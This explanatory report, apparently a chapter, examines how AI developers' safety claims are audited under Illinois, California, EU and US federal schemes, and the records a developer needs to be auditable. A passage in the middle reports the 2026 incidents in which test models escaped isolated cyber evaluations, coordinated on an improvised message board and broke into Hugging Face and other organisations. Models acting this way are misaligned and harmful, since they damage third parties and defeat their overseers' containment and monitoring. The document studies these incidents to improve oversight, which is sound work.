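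The Act does not set a level of risk that every model must stay below. Each developer defines its own danger thresholds in its framework and describes what it does when a model crosses them. Suppose one developer promises to test its safeguards every month and misses two months in a year, while another promises one test a year and carries it out. The auditor might have to report the first developer for departing from its framework and could give the second a clean report, although the first tested ten times as often. Since the state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, cautious lawyers may well advise their clients to promise less. A developer that weakens its framework must still publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. That would give outsiders a record of changes and reasons, which they have often lacked.

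Claim B, that every change to Model X passed a safety review before launch, would be false if the auditor found reviews for only 400 of 430 changes. The auditor might still decide that 93% was "substantial" compliance, because the Act doesn't define the phrase. The developer also sets out in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If it sets a high threshold, most of the 430 changes will never appear in a public report.

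Claim A, about malicious cyber requests, may fall outside the audit altogether. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
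- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal gets Model X to write ransomware and then attacks a hospital with it, the attack does not obviously fit this definition, because a person directed it. An auditor could therefore write a favourable report on the developer without anyone having tested Claim A. Most bad medical advice and emotional dependence on a chatbot also fall outside the definition.

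The audit requirement also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosure. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to report on whether the company met them.

### What the auditor, the state and the public see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a conclusion a year later. The Act mentions materials but not access to models or interviews with staff, so an auditor who wants to test Model X or question its reviewers in private may have to argue that this is reasonably necessary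 too. Because the Act does not specify an AI Assurance Level, one developer's audit might resemble AAL-1 and another's AAL-2.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The published report must include the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it examined, the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they had. Readers can use these details to judge whether the auditor could have known what it claims.

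The developer decides what to redact. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. It also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain one. Without one, the regulator could be in the same position as readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment.

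The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost a developer no more than commissioning a thorough one, though the developer would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about the fine.

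Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the Act as a move from disclosure to verification. That is fair for claims about a company's conduct, since an auditor could catch a developer that published a framework and then ignored it. Cooley also warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is normal legal advice, but a developer that runs its safety reviews through its lawyers to keep them confidential may leave the auditor with much less to read.

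### Whom an audit law covers

New York City tried mandatory audits earlier and on a smaller scale with Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers AI hiring tools. As noted above, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow.

A narrow scope can leave tools out and also make a law harder to enforce. Under a law of this kind, an employer usually has to decide for itself whether its software meets the definition. If it decides the software doesn't, it won't publish an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the software falls outside the law or the company is breaking it without examining the software. Complaints are unlikely to help, because rejected applicants rarely know which program read their application or what it did with it.

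Illinois has partly dealt with this problem. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and officials will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A journalist could compare that list with the companies known to train very large models and ask about any that are missing. Failing to file can cost a company $1,000 a day. But whether a company has to file depends partly on how much computing it used in training, and often only the company knows that figure. Because of the revenue threshold, a company with revenues of $450 million could also sell a model as capable as Model X without ever having an audit.

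### California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, also known as SB 53, and New York's amended RAISE Act came before the Illinois law and supplied much of its wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template common to the three states, in which large developers publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue them. California and New York do not require an audit, so a developer's statement that it complies with SB 53 is a first-party claim. The developer takes some legal risk if the statement is false, but probably nobody outside the company has checked it. Because the laws are so similar, customers in all three states may learn something from the Illinois audits.

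In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether Model X refuses malicious requests would therefore probably not need to register.

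To register, auditors must list the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. The law does not require officials to test those methods, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed. Officials can investigate complaints and remove an auditor for breaking the rules. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards.

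A registered auditor must explain what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. These limitations are often the most informative part of the report. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it. A customer who receives only a summary should ask for the list of limitations.

The law's independence rules bar auditors from evaluating systems they helped to build, and bar firms from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept one while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

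The companion law, SB 813, gives state officials until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and officials must have procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These designations could eventually help settle who is qualified to audit an AI developer, which the White House accord leaves open. However, no developer has to hire one of these organisations.

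CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how lawmakers retreated from certifying AI models. In the first version, approved private bodies would have certified models, and a developer sued over an injury could have used the certificate as a defence. In the next version, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can still present the audit in court, but it does not get automatic protection from a certificate that may have been wrong.

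The definition of an audit also became narrower. An earlier version of SB 813 defined it as a check on whether a model "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. Lawmakers replaced this with the check on internal controls that AB 1405 also uses. There is a good case for the change, because there is no agreed minimum safety standard for frontier models, while auditors have long experience of examining controls. But people who read that a "verification organisation" has audited Model X's developer may reasonably assume that somebody verified the model, so they need to check what the report covers.

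The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes external evaluation, which has the same strengths and limits as the model tests described earlier. Cooley also points to the EU's AI Act, which requires a conformity assessment for certain high-risk systems, and to Vietnam's AI law. Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. Retesting after changes suits AI better than a purely annual check, because a developer may change its model many times between annual audits.

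### Government testing before release

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, tests some major developers' models for national-security risks before release, under voluntary agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026, the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

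A month later, President Trump ordered a further process for models with advanced cyber abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring those abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

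No model passes or fails this review. The threshold is based on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model below it may still have weak safeguards or give dangerous help with biology. Developers can still sell a model above it, because the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. If Model X's developer advertises that "the government reviewed our model before release", customers learn only that officials had a chance to look at it, not what they found or whether the developer fixed anything as a result.

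Government testers have some advantages over private ones. They don't need a developer's fee, and the NSA presumably knows about attacks that outside researchers have never seen. Thirty days is also much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. A government test could be better evidence than most private ones, if outsiders could see enough of it to judge.

The public can so far see very little of the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Officials went through the framework that day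 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

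In September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, signed a letter asking the president to release the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could help big companies shape the rules in their own favour. They also wanted members of Congress, who were considering AI legislation, to have full access.

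The signatories' distinction is sensible. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to do well on them, and details of the threshold might help an adversary. But the government could publish who does the testing, which risks they cover and what happens after a bad result without revealing the questions. Without that information, people outside the process have no criteria for judging a claim that a model "completed federal review".

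The process may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini recounts that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available. Developers aware of this may prefer to cooperate, so the government can obtain changes to a model that no private auditor could insist on. The public, however, may not know what changes the government requested or why.

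Secrecy may also extend to CAISI's work. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect. CAISI's published assessments are valuable because they explain how the testers worked. The Kimi K3 assessment, for instance, showed which models had their safeguards off.

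The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally. This does not show that anyone changed a test result, but the White House also promotes the AI industry and oversees the accord, so it has a stake in what the testers find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", an objection that also applies to secret government tests.

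Illinois will let developers follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own Act, but only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and require independent audits. The review under the executive order would not qualify as it stands, because it is voluntary and includes no independent audit.

### What certificates cover

Companies buying AI products often ask for a certificate instead of reading an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work. A certificate shows that a certifier found such a system in place. It does not measure how any model behaves. Two developers' certificates may look identical even if one lets its model give usable help with 1 in 1,000 malicious requests and the other allows 1 in 20,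 as long as both set their limits through a proper process and keep to them.

The certificate is more relevant to Claim B, since a management system might well include safety reviews. But a certifier who confirms that a company has a review process hasn't necessarily checked that all the year's changes went through it.

In a SOC 2 examination, accountants report on a company's controls, as they have long done for cloud providers and their customers. A bank that uses Model X could learn from the report whether the developer restricted access to the servers holding the bank's data, and whether those restrictions worked over a period of months. The bank would learn almost nothing about the model's answers, because every control in the report could work even if Model X wrote ransomware for anyone who asked.

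AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes closer to testing behaviour because it adds repeated technical tests to the examination of a company's controls. Repeating the tests helps keep the results current. A buyer still needs to know how many tests the certifier ran, who designed the attacks and which version of the agent was tested.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is guidance on how organisations can identify, measure and manage AI risks. It is not a certificate, because it has no fixed requirements that an organisation can meet or fail, and no body attests to the result. Two companies can follow it and make very different choices. A developer that advertises itself as "aligned with NIST" is therefore describing its own approach, unless it also specifies which practices it adopted and who checked them.

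Certificates still have some value. A company with no management system is more likely to forget a safety review, and a thief who breaks into a badly protected server can take Model X's weights however well the model refuses requests. But a buyer who wants evidence for Claim A should ask for the results of a test like the one described earlier. For Claim B, the buyer should ask for an audit that compared the full list of changes with the reviews.

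### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who checks, and against what | What the checker sees and what outsiders get | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires, against the Act's framework and disclosure duties and the developer's own framework | All materials "reasonably necessary"; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | That the developer's thresholds are strict enough, or that any model is safe |
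| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory auditor; the attorney general can enforce the law | Outsiders get the framework and the developer's reports on its models | That anyone outside the company has checked its statements |
| California's AB 1405, from 2029 | Registered auditors, against the controls that state law makes necessary | The auditor must disclose gaps in access; the audited company gets the report and need not publish it | That the state has tested the auditor's methods or endorses its work |
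| California's SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | State officials designate expert auditors; developers need not use them | Officials publish the criteria; each auditor reports yearly on its methods and funding | That a model is safe, or that a developer took reasonable care |
| EU code of practice, external evaluation | Outside evaluators, who examine the model | A reader should ask which version and safeguards they tested | That the result holds for other versions or settings |
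| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, against a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Up to 30 days' access to a covered model; the framework is unpublished | There is no pass, and a model below the threshold may still have weak safeguards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier, against requirements for an AI management system | A buyer should ask which parts of the company the certificate covers | How any model behaves |
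| SOC 2 | An accountant, against criteria for a company's controls | A buyer should ask for the full report, including any exceptions | Whether the model refuses harmful requests |
| AIUC-1 | A certifier, using repeated technical tests of AI agents as well as checks on controls | A buyer should ask for the number of tests, the attacks and the version | That the agent resists attacks outside the tests |
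| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody certifies against it; organisations use it as guidance | A buyer should ask which practices the company adopted | There is no pass, and following the guidance does not prove that the risks are low |

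## Records and routines that make a developer ready for audit

Under any of these schemes, an auditor can check only what the developer recorded. If nobody logged which filters Model X was running last October, an auditor arriving in January cannot find out. A developer is ready for audit when it has the records, access arrangements and routines that let an outsider check a claim without relying on the developer's memory. The developer's own managers need the same records, as several AI developers learned in the summer of 2026.

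### The test-environment incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its network, and on 20 July its investigators connected the two events. OpenAI's models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the platform and announced its involvement on 21 July.

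OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The models broke into Hugging Face during the roughly seven weeks between the internal team's first sighting and the alert of 19 July.

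OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it had been using. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

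*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's institute and OpenAI both disclosed further cases on 5 August. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report relayed by the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). That total doesn't show how many episodes were serious.

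The incidents cast doubt on earlier assurances about containment. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment before the models escaped it. Anthropic incorrectly told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew the machines were connected.

They also showed how little a claim about a public product covers. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the public ChatGPT set-up could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Anthropic likewise states that its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies may be right, but neither had those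 safeguards running at the time.

The scope of OpenAI's published promises matters too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, applied its risk assessments to models released to the public "and in some cases internally". That wording left unclear whether the assessments covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Such a model was mainly responsible for the break-in.

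These are largely the companies' own accounts. METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the alignment problems behind OpenAI's incident, and when Anthropic published its findings, it was discussing a similar review with METR.

### Claims and models

The developer of Model X should begin with a register of all its safety claims. Each entry should give the claim's exact wording, where the company published it, the criteria, the evidence and an expiry date. It should also name one owner, whose job includes withdrawing the claim when the evidence no longer supports it. The register should include claims made in sales presentations and answers to customers' questionnaires, as well as in official reports. An auditor can still check Claim B without a register, but should conclude that the developer does not know everything it has claimed and that probably nobody would notice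 if a claim went out of date.

The developer should also keep an inventory of its models, including experimental models, versions without safeguards and copies held by outside testers. For each one, the inventory should state who can use it, what it can reach and which safeguards are on. A list of products would have left out the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents. Without an inventory, the auditor can report only on the models it was shown, not on the company as a whole.

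The inventory should also cover test environments, including those that partners run. An entry such as "no internet access" needs evidence, so somebody should try to reach the internet from the test machine and record their name, the date and the result. Anthropic lists careful checks of every route to the internet among the measures that could have revealed its problem sooner.

### Test plans and results

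The developer should date its test plan and give a copy to somebody outside the company before the test begins. Without a dated plan, the auditor cannot tell a clean test of 3,000 conversations from the best of five attempts. The auditor can then treat the result as a reason to run a proper test, but not as support for the claim.

The developer should keep every conversation, with its settings and grade, and every failed or abandoned run, with the reason for stopping. In July, Anthropic could find incidents from April because it still had the transcripts. OpenAI's records showed that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the break-in had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A company that kept only final scores could not have found that pattern.

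If the raw outputs are missing, an auditor can repeat the test on today's model but cannot confirm the published result. If only the failed runs are missing, the auditor should assume the published failure rate may be too low. The developer can reduce suspicion by setting its deletion rules in advance, so nobody chooses what to delete after seeing a bad result. It also needs to restrict access to the stored outputs, because those from a safeguards test may include working malware.

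### Changes, launches and incidents

A change log records what changed, when, who approved it, and how each safeguard was set before and after. It should also include exceptions, such as looser filters for a contractor, and these should expire automatically unless somebody renews them. Without this log, the auditor can describe Model X's safeguards only as they were on the day of the visit.

For each launch, the developer should record what evidence the decision-makers had, what they decided, what conditions they set, and who disagreed and why. Such records can support a company's claim that its reviewers have real power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. An auditor could have learned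 about these requests from minutes, without the lawsuit that revealed them to outsiders.

Without decision records, an auditor can confirm that Model X was launched, but not that anyone judged it safe. However, people may write less candidly if they expect a court to read their objections. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping a short, factual summary of each objection and letting the person who raised it approve the wording.

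An incident record should start with the first odd observation, even if nobody yet knows what it means. It should show who was told, what they decided, what they fixed, who checked the fix, and who allowed work to restart. At OpenAI, somebody searching a shared record might have connected the message board seen in May with the outage in July.

OpenAI has since clarified its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can use the times in the log to check whether responders followed a rule like that.

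In a later incident, on 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to OpenAI's account in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). That is much faster than seven weeks, but an auditor should still ask whether the alert belonged to the most severe class and, if so, why the pause took so much longer than 30 minutes.

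An empty incident log is weak evidence of safety, especially at a company that runs thousands of agents. The auditor can test incident reporting by staging a harmless incident and checking whether the right people hear about it. Without a log, the auditor cannot tell whether the developer had no incidents or failed to notice them.

### Internal audit and access for outsiders

Every few months, employees who do not run the safety controls should check a sample of these records and report to the board. They can use an outside auditor's methods, such as comparing the list of changes with the servers' records. The internal teams that the White House accord requires by the end of December could do this work, as long as they don't audit controls they operate. If a developer has no internal audit, an outside auditor has to do more checking itself and has less reason to think the records it did not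 examine are as good as those it did.

Finally, before an auditor arrives, the developer should prepare accounts, a secure room, a version of Model X without safeguards, a confidentiality agreement and a list of staff who can answer questions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's protocols cover secure on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Another developer could use these topics as a checklist.

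Some material may be too sensitive to show auditors at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise it for them. The auditors would then need to test the summaries, for example by having the same system summarise documents they are allowed to read.

A good way for a developer to rehearse is to ask an employee from another department to answer one audit question using only the access that outsiders will get. If that access isn't ready when the audit starts, an auditor with three weeks may spend two of them waiting for accounts. The auditor should not assume that the developer is hiding something, but it must limit its conclusion to what it was able to examine.

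### The evidence for Claims A and B

An auditor has to ask of every record who could have changed it. The table sets this out for Model X.

| Claim | Item | Source | Who could have altered it | How an outsider would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Test plan and pass mark | Evaluation team | The team, until a copy leaves the company | Compare it with the copy deposited before the test |
| A | All conversations, including abandoned runs | The test system's automatic records | Engineers who can delete files | Compare the number of runs with computing bills; rerun a random sample |
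| A | Grades | The grading model and human reviewers | Whoever set up the grader or edited its verdicts | Regrade a sample, and add answers already known to be harmful |
| A | The version and settings tested | Configuration record | Release engineers | Match it to the servers' signed logs; send requests from an ordinary account |
| A | Settings during the 90 days | Server logs | Administrators, and anyone who holds the signing key | Compare the logs with fingerprints deposited outside the company each day |
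| A | Misuse and jailbreaks after launch | Monitoring, customers and researchers | Staff who close cases | Search public forums; ask researchers what they reported |
| B | The list of changes | Release system | Release engineers | Compare it with what the servers were running |
| B | Reviews and their dates | Review system | Reviewers and administrators | Use the dates that the system recorded; have a specialist redo some reviews |
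| B | Criteria for passing a review | Written policy | The policy's owner | Check which edition was in force at each launch |
| B | Launch decisions and dissent | Minutes | Whoever writes or approves them | Interview the people who disagreed |
| B | Emergency exceptions | Exception log | The manager who approved them | Look for launches in the server logs that have no normal approval |

Two records that agree are stronger evidence when different people control them. A release engineer who left a change off the list of changes would also need someone to alter the server logs to hide it. If one administrator can edit both records, their agreement shows much less, and the developer should keep one of them where that person can't edit it.

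### Showing that the tested system is the deployed one

Suppose the evaluators tested version 2.1 in February and customers began using "version 2.1" in March. Somebody may have changed the files in between without changing the label. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can show whether they did. It is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model's weights, so a developer can share it safely.

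For Model X, the procedure would have five steps:

1. Before the test, the developer fingerprints the weights and a configuration record, which lists the system prompt, filters, monitoring, tools and access rules.
2. It deposits both fingerprints with the auditor or another outsider, who notes the date.
3. Each server calculates the fingerprints again when it loads the model and whenever the configuration changes, and writes them in a log with the time.
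4. The server signs each log entry with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has edited it since.
5. The auditor compares the tested fingerprints with every server's log for the 90 days. It also sends some requests through the public app and looks for them in the logs.

Each log entry should include the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that deleting or changing an old entry breaks the chain. A developer that controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the beginning. It can make such a rewrite detectable by sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, because the rebuilt chain would not match the fingerprints the outsider holds.

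Matching fingerprints show only that two files are identical, not that the model is safe, that the test was any good, or that customers use the model as the testers did. A signature shows only which key signed an entry, so a dishonest administrator with the key can sign a false one. Someone could also rig a server to report the February fingerprint while running something else. Special hardware that takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads makes this harder, but the auditor then has to trust the hardware.

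The records may also be incomplete. If the developer runs some servers outside the logging system, the auditor will still see a perfect match on all the others. Step 5 therefore includes requests from the public app, ideally from several accounts and countries, because companies often test a new version on a small share of users.

Fingerprints can also differ for innocent reasons. Developers often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the file and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The simplest solution is to test the compressed version that customers will get. If the developer tested only the original, it needs separate evidence that compression did not weaken the safeguards.

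### Validity conditions and retests

The February result supports Claim A only while the weights, prompt, filters, monitoring, tools and kind of users stay the same and no working jailbreak is publicly available. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of settings.

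Companies already use some triggers of this kind. Many safety policies specify when and how often the company will run evaluations, as METR found in its comparison. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A developer could set these triggers for Claim A:

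| Trigger | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version 2.2 replaces 2.1 | Runs the full test before making the claim about 2.2 |
| New tool | The app can now run code | Withdraws the claim, adds requests that the tool makes possible, and runs the full test |
| Changed safeguards | Looser filters, so that the app refuses fewer legitimate security questions | Withdraws the claim and runs the full test |
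| New kind of user | Companies can connect their own automated software to Model X | Keeps the claim for ordinary accounts and tests the new use separately |
| Incident | A working jailbreak appears on a forum | Suspends the claim, fixes the flaw, has a red team attack the fix, and runs the full test |

A new tool is the easiest trigger to overlook because the model itself stays the same. Suppose version 2.1 launches on 1 March after a clean test of 3,000 conversations. In 1,200 of them, Model X could not have given usable help even without its safeguards. On 10 April the developer adds a tool that lets the model run the code it writes and correct the errors. Model X can now carry out 600 of those requests.

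If the safeguards let through one in 100 of the 600, repeating the test would produce about six failures in 3,000 conversations, or 2 in 1,000, which is twice the limit. This could happen even though the weights still have the same fingerprint and every filter is still on. The February result supports Claim A only for the 40 days before 10 April. The one-in-100 figure is invented, so the claim might still be true after that date, but the developer has no evidence for it. On the day it adds the tool, the developer should tell customers who rely on the claim, without waiting for the new results.

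The example also shows a flaw in Claim A, whose terms list the system prompt, filters and monitoring, but not tools. A developer could argue that no "listed setting" had changed and keep advertising the claim. Claim B's definition of a change also omits tools, so the new tool might have launched without a safety review. Both definitions should include tools.

With about eight changes a week, the developer could not run the full test after each one. A quick test of 300 conversations can give a warning. If a change raised the failure rate to 1 in 100, the quick test would show at least one failure about 95% of the time. At 2 in 1,000, it would do so only 45% of the time, so a quick test with no failures is not enough to renew the claim. The developer could instead group its changes into a monthly release and run the full test on that, or keep an unchanged version running for customers, such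 as banks, who need the claim to hold.

### OpenAI's reviews before each wider use

OpenAI changed its review process after the incidents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model can move to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its behavior and how easy it is to monitor. These tests matter because the staff version can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages and source code. OpenAI had already introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider internal use. Public release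 requires further tests and a system card, and the most capable models also go to outside testers.

The changes also include safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

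Requiring a review before staff can use a model is an improvement, since many companies' promises focus on public release. But it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during research, before any of these reviews take place. The isolation, the monitoring and the documents required before training are more relevant to that kind of failure. An auditor should therefore not accept a complete set of release reviews as evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

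An auditor would also want to know what counts as passing a review, who can block a model, and which models have failed or been delayed. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, which suggests that it does not always do so. The safety committee that Kolter chairs oversees the process.

OpenAI also has a policy of investigating any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and disclosing it where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. An auditor could ask to see every proposal that the group turned down, because outsiders see only the incidents that OpenAI chose to publish.

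### Small developers and the risk of paperwork

Software can do much of this record-keeping, such as fingerprinting a model, logging settings and saving conversations, with little effort from staff. Human review takes much more time. If a company with ten employees repeated the full Claim A test every 90 days and had an expert read every conversation, at 400 hours a time, it would use about 1,600 hours a year, or almost 9% of its roughly 18,000 working hours. An automated grader would save most of those hours, but somebody would still have to check the grader.

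A small developer should probably make fewer and narrower claims, and keep good records for those. It can share a testing laboratory with other companies, or ask a board member to do the internal audit if all its staff have worked on the product. Many small companies build on a larger developer's model without having its weights, so they cannot fingerprint them. They can instead record the supplier's version name and their own prompts, filters and tools. Their claims should then state that they depend on the supplier's word that the model has not changed.

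Large companies can afford to keep these records, but they may start to treat them as the safety work itself. A team that has to complete eight review forms a week can easily spend more time describing Model X's filters than improving them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI already had a validated test environment, a response plan and staff who had seen the early signs. Another form would not have helped unless it reached someone who understood it and could stop the tests.

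Some records are worth keeping even if nobody reads them at first. Anthropic's transcripts from April seemed of little use until July, when they became the only way to find out what its models had done. A developer can have software collect such records and save its staff's time for those that require judgement, such as incident reports and objections to a launch. The internal auditors can then check whether the records staff write lead to anything. If a year's reviews and incident reports never delayed a launch, changed a safeguard or led to another test, the board should ask why the company is writing them.
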